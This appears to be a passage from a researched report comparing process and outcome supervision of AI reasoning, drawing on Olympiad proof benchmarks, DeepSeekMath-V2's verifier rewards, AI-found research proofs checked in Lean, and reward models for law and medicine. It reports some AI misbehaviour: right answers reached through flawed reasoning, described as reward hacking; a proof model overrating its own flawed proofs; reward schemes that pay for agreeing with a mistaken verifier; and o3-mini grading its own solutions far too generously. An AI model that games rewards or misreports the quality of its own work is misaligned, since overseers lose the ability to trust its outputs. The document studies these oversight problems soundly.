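The drop in scores from MATH to the USAMO exaggerates the difference between answers and proofs, because the USAMO is also much harder. Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two at a more similar level of difficulty in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They assembled 400 Olympiad problems with short answers and 60 that require proofs, and had experts grade the proofs.

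| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The basic proofs are fairer to compare with the short answers than the advanced proofs are, because the advanced set imitates complete IMO papers while the short-answer set includes many easier problems. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were less than five points apart on short answers but 30 points apart on basic proofs. The version of Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO did better on basic proofs than on short answers. A model's score for answers was therefore a poor guide to its score for proofs.

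A cleaner comparison keeps the problems the same and checks the reasoning behind right answers. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs by six models. On problems from final-answer contests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gave right answers about equally often. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

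Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found a larger gap. They collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ to 146 contest problems with final answers, and graduate students with contest experience checked the reasoning in three rounds. The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 39.7% both correctly and with sound reasoning. So 59 of the 117 right answers came with flawed reasoning, a trace error of about 50%, which is close to the higher of the two Olympiad-level rates in *ProcessBench*. On the 31 problems from the IMO, the models gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning. Across the whole collection, which also included proof problems, most of the flaws were logical fallacies (59.8%) or guesses (34.1%).

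Guo and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards encourage models to take shortcuts, which they call reward hacking. Their data shows that a right answer to a hard problem is weak evidence of right reasoning. It doesn't show that outcome rewards made the reasoning worse, because the study tested only two models, both trained on such rewards. On the Putnam problems that Arcuschin and colleagues used, reasoning models took fewer illogical shortcuts than other models did.

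### How far the gap had closed by 2026

Several of the same researchers run MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. Their paper *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the next year's USAMO alongside scores on final-answer contests.

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
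| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

The best score had risen from 30% to 98.2% in about a year. GPT-5.5's result is about 41 points out of 42. According to *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), the best of the 340 human contestants scored 35, and the median was 6. But the gap between final-answer and proof scores had closed only for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points lower on proofs.

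In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score at the IMO (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 the year before. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solving all six of the 2026 problems, while weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs.

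Models also report failure more often than they used to. Of more than 1,700 wrong solutions in *The Open Proof Corpus*, only 114 included an admission that the model could not solve the problem. In August 2026, MathArena asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to prove false statements taken from the research literature, and none of its 168 responses claimed a proof.

High scores aren't enough to determine what kind of feedback produced them, and therefore whether process supervision closed the gap. But DeepSeek published the method behind one of the first models to do well on proofs.

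### How DeepSeek trained a model on proofs

Ten months after DeepSeek released R1, a team at the company wrote in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) that rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee correct reasoning and can't be applied to theorems, which may have no final answer. They therefore trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades as rewards.

They began with 17,503 contest problems that asked for proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians scored a sample on a simple scale. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but small errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. The verifier then learned to list the faults in a proof and give it a score. Its reward was

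1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

provided that it kept to the required format.

This reward depends only on the score. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because it omits a case. A verifier that also gives 0.5 but criticizes a valid step earns the full reward. To make the criticisms trustworthy, the team added a second check, called meta-verification. Mathematicians rated the verifier's written criticisms according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. The team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, this improvement was measured by the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it.

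The next step was to train a model to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. When Shao and colleagues asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that an honest assessment also counted:

reward = 0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-criticism, from 0 to 1. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

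| Verifier's score (s) | Model's own score (s′) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that cannot solve a problem scores higher by admitting this than by claiming its proof is correct. In practice, claiming that a half-right proof is correct would usually earn less than 0.50, because a self-assessment that overlooks the faults should also get a low m. The best strategy is to find and fix the faults before answering.

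However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier mistakenly gives a fatally flawed proof a score of 1, the model earns 1.00 by calling the proof perfect and only 0.76 by admitting that it is worthless. The prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but this is true only of cheating that the verifier can detect.

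As the model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples. At first, people labelled them with help from the verifier's criticisms. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek automated the labelling. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checked every fault it reported. If enough of the harshest criticisms were confirmed, the proof got the lowest score. If none of the reported faults were confirmed, it got a score of 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

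Reading a proof repeatedly helps with faults that the verifier catches only occasionally. If one reading has a 5% chance of catching a fault, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. But more readings will not help if the verifier cannot detect the fault at all.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and criticised each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. Those problems were public before DeepSeek released the model, but a related DeepSeek model using the same search method later scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam. The contest's own graders marked that attempt, and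 its score would have ranked among the top three human contestants.

### Process supervision without step labels

DeepSeekMath-V2 doesn't use process supervision in the strict sense, because it gets one score for the whole proof and no labels for individual steps. That score isn't ordinary outcome supervision either. The reasoning in a proof is the result being graded, so a competent grader gives 0 to a solution that states the right conclusion after a fatal error.

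The closest precedent for DeepSeek's method is OpenAI's use of its large PRM to judge whole solutions, which worked better than answer checking but worse than step labels. DeepSeek's method has the same weakness during training, because a proof with one bad step out of thirty gets a low score that doesn't identify the bad step. The verifier does locate mistakes, since its instructions tell it to examine the key steps and explain the effect of each error. The model receives these explanations when it revises a proof, but its reward contains only numbers.

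Scoring whole proofs avoids one of the difficulties that led DeepSeek to abandon PRMs when developing R1, because nobody has to define a step. The model can also explore and backtrack before it writes the proof. The verifier judges only the finished proof, so a high score is not evidence that the proof faithfully reflects the reasoning that produced it.

Shao and colleagues compared their model with other companies' models, not with a version trained on step labels. Their work shows that feedback on reasoning can improve performance where there is no answer to check, but not whether feedback on each step would have done better. They also didn't test whether the proofs became easier for people to follow.

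### How well graders agree

DeepSeek's method depends on experts who can say which proofs are valid. For contest proofs, they mostly agree. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus*, and they gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

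This gives p ≈ 5%. The true rate may be higher, because most disagreements arose when one judge missed an error, and an expert is more likely to miss an error that another expert has missed.

About 43% of the proofs in the collection were correct. If the proofs that two judges graded were correct at the same rate, Cohen's kappa for the judges was about 0.80. DeepMind's raters had a kappa of 0.34 on school word problems, but the two figures aren't exactly comparable because DeepMind's covers only solutions with right answers, where flaws are hardest to see. Still, experts can judge a difficult proof at least as consistently as DeepMind's raters judged simple arithmetic.

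Experts agree less about partial credit. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, and two experts graded them. The experts gave the same score out of 7 to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.76, better than that of any AI grader in the study. The graders in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) settled such small differences by discussing them.

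AI graders have improved quickly since 2025, when o3-mini gave its own USAMO solutions an average of 19.5 points and human graders gave them 0.9. For the 2026 contest, MathArena used a jury of three models and took the lowest of their scores. The jury's totals for the three models with published comparisons were within one percentage point of the final human grades. But the human reviewers had read the jury's explanations. For two geometry problems, many solutions contained pages of algebra that the reviewers were able to check, but checking it would have taken too long, so they assumed that the jury had found all the errors. This is a small example of work that is hard to oversee even when the overseers are experts and the rules are clear.

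NVIDIA's Nemotron system submitted proofs of all six 2026 IMO problems after a panel of models had approved each one. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the official graders gave four of them full marks and the other two 1 point each. A separate jury of models had also given those two proofs too much credit. If a developer had used these models' verdicts as rewards, training would have reinforced both failed proofs.

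The official graders could correct the mistake because mathematicians agree on what a proof is. Contest problems also have known solutions, and an expert can usually read an answer in one sitting. A policy recommendation has none of these advantages. Olympiad proofs therefore support the claim that process supervision works where nobody can check the outcome, but only for cases where qualified people can agree on whether the reasoning is sound.

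Agreement among graders is already weaker in research mathematics. When several mathematicians graded AI solutions to 18 research-level questions for *IMProofBench* (2025), they agreed at least 80% of the time on only half the questions. Some marked a solution wrong because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed.

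## Research mathematics in 2026: solutions beyond the human level

Contest problems have known solutions, but the safety argument for process supervision is mostly about work that overseers could not do themselves. Until recently, researchers studying that situation in mathematics had to simulate it by withholding help that people could easily have given.

### Supervising hard problems with easy ones

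In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran such a simulation on MATH, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as problems people can supervise and levels 4 and 5 as problems people cannot. The models got worked solutions and step labels for the easy problems but only the questions for the hard ones. Sun and colleagues likened the hard problems to the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of open questions in mathematics.

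"Easy-to-Hard Generalization" (Sun et al., 2024) argues that judging a solution is easier than finding one, so a reward model trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. The paper uses the reward model's scores both to choose among finished solutions and as rewards in reinforcement learning. A 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of the 500 test problems right when the scores were used to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% through reinforcement learning, but most of its improvement was on the easy problems.

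| Reward used to train the 7-billion-parameter model | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Final answers to easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| The same, plus PRM scores on all problems | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

These percentages correspond to 238 easy and 262 hard test problems. The full method therefore solved about 23 more easy problems than the model had before, but only 3 more hard ones. It solved two more hard problems than training on final answers alone. Sun and colleagues concluded that PRM rewards are more useful than final-answer rewards for hard tasks, but a difference of two problems could easily be due to chance.

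A program estimated the step labels in this version from final answers. With human labels from PRM800K, the gain on hard problems was seven, but the lead over final-answer training was again two. A different training algorithm also reached 16.0% on the hard problems when trained only on easy questions, but fell to 10.7% when trained on both easy and hard questions.

Choosing among finished solutions gave better evidence, because the reward models' advantage over a majority vote was larger on hard problems. There was a similar gain in programming. A 34-billion-parameter model completely solved 18 of 300 interview-level problems when it wrote one program for each, and 32 when a reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs for each. That reward model was an outcome reward model (ORM), so the result supports learning from easy problems more than step labels.

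Difficulty levels are a poor proxy for mathematics beyond human ability. A level 5 problem is a harder exercise of the same kind as a level 3 problem, and the gold medallist whom Hendrycks and colleagues tested solved 18 of 20 MATH problems by hand. The model failed five out of six hard problems, and the simulated overseers were at least as capable as the model but withheld what they knew.

Sun and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a separate set of problems from all five difficulty levels, so the answers to hard problems apparently influenced the result. This method wouldn't work with unsolved problems because nobody knows their answers.

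### A disproof that mathematicians could read

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours and each pair includes two points. Erdős found that a finer grid gives more. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², each grid point away from the edge has 12 others at a distance of 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those 12 points one unit away.

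Larger numbers can be written as sums of two squares in more ways, so the number of neighbours keeps growing as the grid does, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, and most experts believed this. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0.

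The construction replaces the grid with number systems of higher and higher dimension, and then projects their points onto a plane. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a system of dimension f supplies 1,000^f points, each with 2^f neighbours at distance 1. The number of neighbours is then a fixed power of the number of points:

2^f ≈ (1,000^f)^0.1 = n^0.1

The number of pairs therefore grows like n^1.1. The real proof must also account for points near the edge, and it gives an exponent much closer to 1.

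OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the argument. Nine of them then published their own version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their proof is about four pages long, though it relies on established theorems from algebraic number theory. Bloom had listed the problem among ten leading open Erdős problems on 16 April, and OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May, so the checking and rewriting probably took no more than a few weeks.

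The mathematicians understood the proof well enough to improve it. Will Sawin noticed that one prime number was enough where the model had used many. He also showed that δ can be 0.014, whereas the original proof gave no explicit value. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a public discussion of the best possible exponent that began the day after the announcement.

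The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, but staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to make the proof more readable before the outside experts wrote their version.

Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the result had taught mathematicians something. The result showed that deep number theory has more to contribute to such geometric questions than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could more easily imagine a model doing that without deep insight.

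To make this intuition more precise, Gowers described a measure of difficulty that his research group had discussed. If k is the number of bits in a hint and t is the time an expert needs to complete the proof after receiving it, then

difficulty ≈ 2^k + t

where 2^k is the number of hints the expert might have to try if nobody supplied the right one. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, or somewhat more here because so few people expected the conjecture to be false. Gowers guessed that an expert would have needed only a fairly short series of hints to find this proof. If so, the model was better than people at searching for the idea, but the idea itself was well within their reach. Gowers still expected AI to solve many problems soon that would be harder to explain away.

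OpenAI also published an abridged chain of thought, in which the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look" comes before the idea that worked. Gowers noted that much additional thinking might lie behind each written step, even though the text looks like a readable record of a discovery. The nine mathematicians could confirm the theorem without knowing whether there was such thinking.

### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

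The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn one set of coordinates into another using only polynomials. Suppose that such a function can be reversed near every point, so that nearby inputs never give the same output. The conjecture was that it can then be reversed everywhere. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came from work with the company's model Claude Fable. The function turns (x, y, z) into (A, B, C), where

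A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The check has two parts. The first is to calculate the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the function changes volume near each point. It is −2 everywhere, and because it is never 0 the function can be reversed locally. The second is to find different inputs with the same output. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so

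A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

and the other coordinates are just as easy to work out.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Others did the same with Lean, which OpenAI also uses.

These formulas settle the conjecture but do not show why the example works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant could have been nonzero, yet all of them vanish. Tao called this "a massive miracle" and thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example.

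Tao's post, which appeared the next day, develops a geometric explanation that mathematicians had already found. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so three different pairs give the same cubic. This is why three points share an output. As long as the root of the linear expression stays apart from the roots of the quadratic, the original linear factor can still be identified after a small change, so the function can be reversed locally.

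One part of the explanation is still missing. It requires the pairs to form a space that three ordinary coordinates can describe, which they do with the right restriction. Tao proved this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, tried a different approach and could explain which terms appear in the formulas but not their coefficients. People were certain of the result within a day, so months of further study could only improve their understanding of it.

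### What Lean certifies

Few results are as easy to check as the Jacobian counterexample. The usual tool for checking a long proof by machine is Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify them. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct.

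A Lean proof begins with a formal statement of the theorem. The rest of the file has to derive that statement from basic axioms and from theorems that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

Lean therefore provides something like ideal step labels and a reliable verdict on the whole proof. A human labeller who wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will approve few long proofs, but Lean can check thousands of lines without this problem. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance disproof with 14,831 lines, and a separate version has about 33,000. The mathematicians' account takes four pages because they could leave out everything an expert would accept or look up, whereas a Lean proof can include steps that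 do not help a human reader at all.

Lean leaves people two main jobs, and the first is to check what the proof assumes. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) that the files OpenAI published in August 2026 for ten earlier results contained no such gaps. Authors can also assume a known theorem without proving it. The 14,831-line version does this with two results from number theory, and the researchers compared the formal statements of both with the original publications by hand.

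The other job is to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one. In the unit distance problem, a 10 × 10 grid has 180 pairs of points one unit apart, or about 100^1.13. A 100 × 100 grid has 19,800 pairs, or about 10,000^1.07. It is easy to prove that for each large square number n there is some δ above 0 such that n points can have at least n^(1+δ) of these pairs, because δ can shrink as n grows. Disproving Erdős's conjecture requires a single δ that works for infinitely many n. The two statements use nearly the same words in a different order, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

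Reading statements is much less work than reading proofs. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze notes that checking the translation of OpenAI's August results means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But if the same AI system writes and proves the statements, they become the weak point, because an error in them would pass every later check.

### The Unique Games proof

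Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns large systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, where the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. According to the conjecture, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that most experts think have none. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by an internal model, along with 371 other results. It also released Lean versions of some of the results, including the proof of the conjecture.

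Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of these proofs. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist whose wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply, and many of its citations were irrelevant. To find out what one central component was supposed to achieve, she asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper.

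A human proof of a weaker, related statement gives some idea of the scale. Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had just proved it when they heard rumours of OpenAI's result and rushed out a 95-page draft, the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported. They warned readers that the mathematics was complete but the presentation still needed work.

Moshkovitz spent the following weeks almost entirely on OpenAI's proof, working with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October, according to Aaronson's later posts, including *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she probably understood it as well as anyone. She identified the main innovation as a new kind of code (a systematic way of adding redundancy to information) and gave a public lecture about it on 4 November. In three hours, she explained the code and how it avoided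 the obstacles that had stopped earlier attempts, but she did not reach the soundness analysis, the part that rules out good solutions where there should be none. Other experts were still preparing clearer written accounts.

The proof was therefore hard but not impossible to follow. Lean had verified it before anyone could explain it, whereas in the unit distance case mathematicians became certain by understanding the argument. Aaronson gave both kinds of reason for believing another AI proof, of a conjecture he had helped formulate. He had not yet understood the proof himself, but it had a Lean certificate, and other experts had read it and written a clear exposition.

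The rest of the October release had no such checks. Huxiu reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day and corrected 14 others because of sign errors. Lean would have rejected any formal proof that depended on a sign error, but it can't check a paper until someone translates it into Lean.

Understanding the proofs takes people far longer than finding them took the model. An updated version of *The Mathocalypse* reports that each solved problem took about three hours of a high-end model's time, and that the company solved roughly a tenth of the 4,000 problems it tried. If an expert needed one month to digest each of the 372 results, digesting all of them would take 31 years of expert work. The advisory group OpenAI consulted called the release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding".

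Anthropic, by contrast, paid Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write a readable version of one of its discoveries before announcing it. Its model had supplied the crucial idea for faster algorithms for two well-known problems. Aaronson saw drawbacks in both companies' approaches. OpenAI's leaves mathematicians to race one another through messy proofs for little credit, while Anthropic's lets a private company choose who explains its discoveries. In both cases, producing a correct proof did not automatically produce a readable one.

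### An unusually good checker

Research mathematics now includes AI work that its overseers had tried and failed to do themselves, and that can be reliably checked, which GSM8K and MATH could not offer. Researchers could take a proof that Lean has certified, plant errors in the written version, and see whether mathematicians or weaker models find them in a limited time. They could also test whether a PRM trained on contest solutions recognises sound steps in a proof like the Unique Games one. This second test is closer to the question that Sun and colleagues wanted to answer.

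In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced theorems, not comparisons of training methods, so their success doesn't favour either process or outcome supervision. The results also varied in how hard they were for an overseer to judge. People had not managed to find the Jacobian counterexample, but a good student can check it. Only the Unique Games proof had an argument that experts found hard to judge, and they had weeks to study it, a certificate to reassure them and no decision that depended on the result.

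Most other work has no equivalent of Lean. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may need help from AI as tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. Lean works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want. The unit distance theorem fits in a sentence, but nobody can write a formal statement that a thirty-year economic policy is wise. Stuhlmüller and Byun objected to outcome measures on the grounds that people cannot fully specify a good long-term result. A proof checker needs that specification before it can begin. Even in software, where Lean started, someone has to write down what the program should do.

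The Unique Games case also shows how much a checker reduces the risk of relying on AI for explanations. Moshkovitz used one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, to understand a proof by another. If Astra had explained a step wrongly, she might have lost a few days, but the theorem would still have been true. An official who asks one AI system to explain another's policy advice has no such checker, so a convincing but mistaken explanation could lead directly to a bad decision.

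## Law, medicine and open-ended work: the comparison outside mathematics

A proof checker such as Lean can't verify a diagnosis or a legal argument. Multiple-choice exams in medicine and law are easier to study because each question has one correct option, even when experts would disagree about the reasoning behind it. Researchers can therefore use these exams to repeat the mathematics experiments and see whether process supervision still does better than outcome supervision.

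Most of this work uses MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions, each with ten options. Its 14 categories include law, health, history and philosophy as well as mathematics and physics.

### Teaching a reward model other subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tested PRMs trained only on mathematics. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution's vote counted in proportion to the lowest score the PRM gave any of its steps. Suppose three solutions choose option C, with lowest scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two choose option D, with 0.8 and 0.7. A majority vote picks C, but the weighted vote picks D by 1.5 to 0.7.

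The mathematical PRMs helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry but made almost no difference in most other subjects. VersaPRM is a PRM trained on OpenAI's PRM800K and then trained further on 84,098 solutions to questions from all 14 categories. Labelling so many solutions by hand would have been expensive, so a larger Llama model looked for the first bad step in each.

| Subject | Majority vote | Gain from a mathematical PRM (points) | Gain from VersaPRM (points) |
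|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| All 14 categories | 57.2% | +1.0 | +4.1 |

The largest gain is in law, but it is only 11 or 12 of the 145 questions. Zeng and colleagues also trained two more PRMs on equal amounts of new data, one on mathematics alone and the other on a mixture of subjects. The PRM trained on the mixture worked better, and was slightly better even in mathematics. A PRM apparently has to learn what a sound step looks like in each field, and it learns little about law from PRM800K.

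VersaPRM is weaker evidence that process supervision works outside mathematics than it appears. It outperformed a majority vote and PRMs that hadn't been trained on legal questions, but Zeng and colleagues didn't train an ORM on the same solutions. The gain could therefore have come from the step labels or simply from training on law.

### Four reward models on the same questions

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained an ORM and a PRM of the usual, discriminative kind, which read a solution and return only scores. They also trained a generative version of each, which writes a critique of the solution before giving its verdict. The generative PRM judges each step in turn and stops at the first mistake, while the generative ORM gives a single verdict on the whole solution.

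The comparison began with mathematics, where the reward models were trained on PRM800K and chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. The discriminative PRM did better than the discriminative ORM, in line with OpenAI's original result. With the smallest models, the discriminative ORM did worse than a majority vote. Both generative models did better than both discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

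For the other subjects, Lee and colleagues reused the VersaPRM solutions and step labels. They tested the four reward models on 2,063 MMLU-Pro questions, with solutions from five models. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly when each reward model picked the best of 16 solutions.

| Solutions written by | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
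|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The PRM no longer has an advantage over the ORM. Among the discriminative models, the ORM leads by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about four questions, which is no real difference. Among the generative models, the ORM leads by 3.7 points and wins with all five sets of solutions. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is a little harsh. The generative PRM did worse than the discriminative models when choosing from only a few solutions, but with 16 it matched them on average.

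VersaPRM's success is therefore weak evidence that step labels help. On solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, the discriminative PRM beat majority voting by 7.3 points, and an ORM trained on the same solutions without step labels beat majority voting by 7.4. Step labels may still help when data is scarce. When Lee and colleagues trained each reward model on one subject at a time, both discriminative models got much worse, and the ORM's performance fell slightly more.

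The team also tested the reward models on exams they had not been trained for, including MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law). Both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on one of the two sets of solutions and about equalled it on the other. This evidence rests on solutions from only two small models, because the other three models that wrote solutions did very badly on these exams, even compared with random guessing.

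### An outcome model that checks the steps

The most successful of the four reward models is less of an outcome model than its name suggests. Its instructions are to act as a teacher of the subject and verify the solution step by step. It learned to do this by imitating critiques written by another model, QwQ-32B. Lee and colleagues kept a critique only if its final verdict agreed with the answer key, and never checked its assessments of individual steps.

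So the generative ORM examines the process, but it is trained on the outcome. DeepMind's ORM had also learned to judge steps after training on final answers alone. The result shows only that a developer may not need step labels to train a model that checks reasoning, not that such checking is useless.

Part of the advantage also comes from extra computation. The generative ORM wrote ten critiques of each solution and averaged their verdicts. This took about 0.057 seconds per solution on the researchers' hardware, over a hundred times as long as the 0.0005 seconds a discriminative model took. The generative PRM took just over half as long as the generative ORM because it stopped at the first mistake.

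An example from its training data shows how a solution can misstate the law when only its verdict has to be right. In a law question, a shopper sees that a display case is about to fall on a stranger and does nothing, though she could have helped without any risk. The solution correctly says that she had no duty to act, but it also says that Good Samaritan laws protect people who fail to help. In fact, they protect people who help and accidentally cause harm.

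The critique states the law correctly but approves the solution's reasoning, apparently failing to detect that the solution had the law backwards. Because the critique's verdict matched the answer key, it became a training example. A lawyer labelling the steps would have marked that line as wrong. The error is harmless on a multiple-choice exam, but a client who relied on it might be afraid to help someone in danger.

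### How step scores accumulate error

Lee and colleagues give two main reasons why PRMs lose their advantage outside mathematics. The first is that a PRM can make a mistake at every step. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it passes 82% of sound ten-step solutions but only 13% of sound 100-step ones. A human labeller with the same error rate would produce the same result.

The PRM may then prefer short, bad solutions to long, good ones. Suppose it also misses 40% of wrong steps. A three-step solution with one wrong step gets through with probability

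0.4 × 0.98² ≈ 38%

A sound solution with 48 or more steps is less likely to get through than that.

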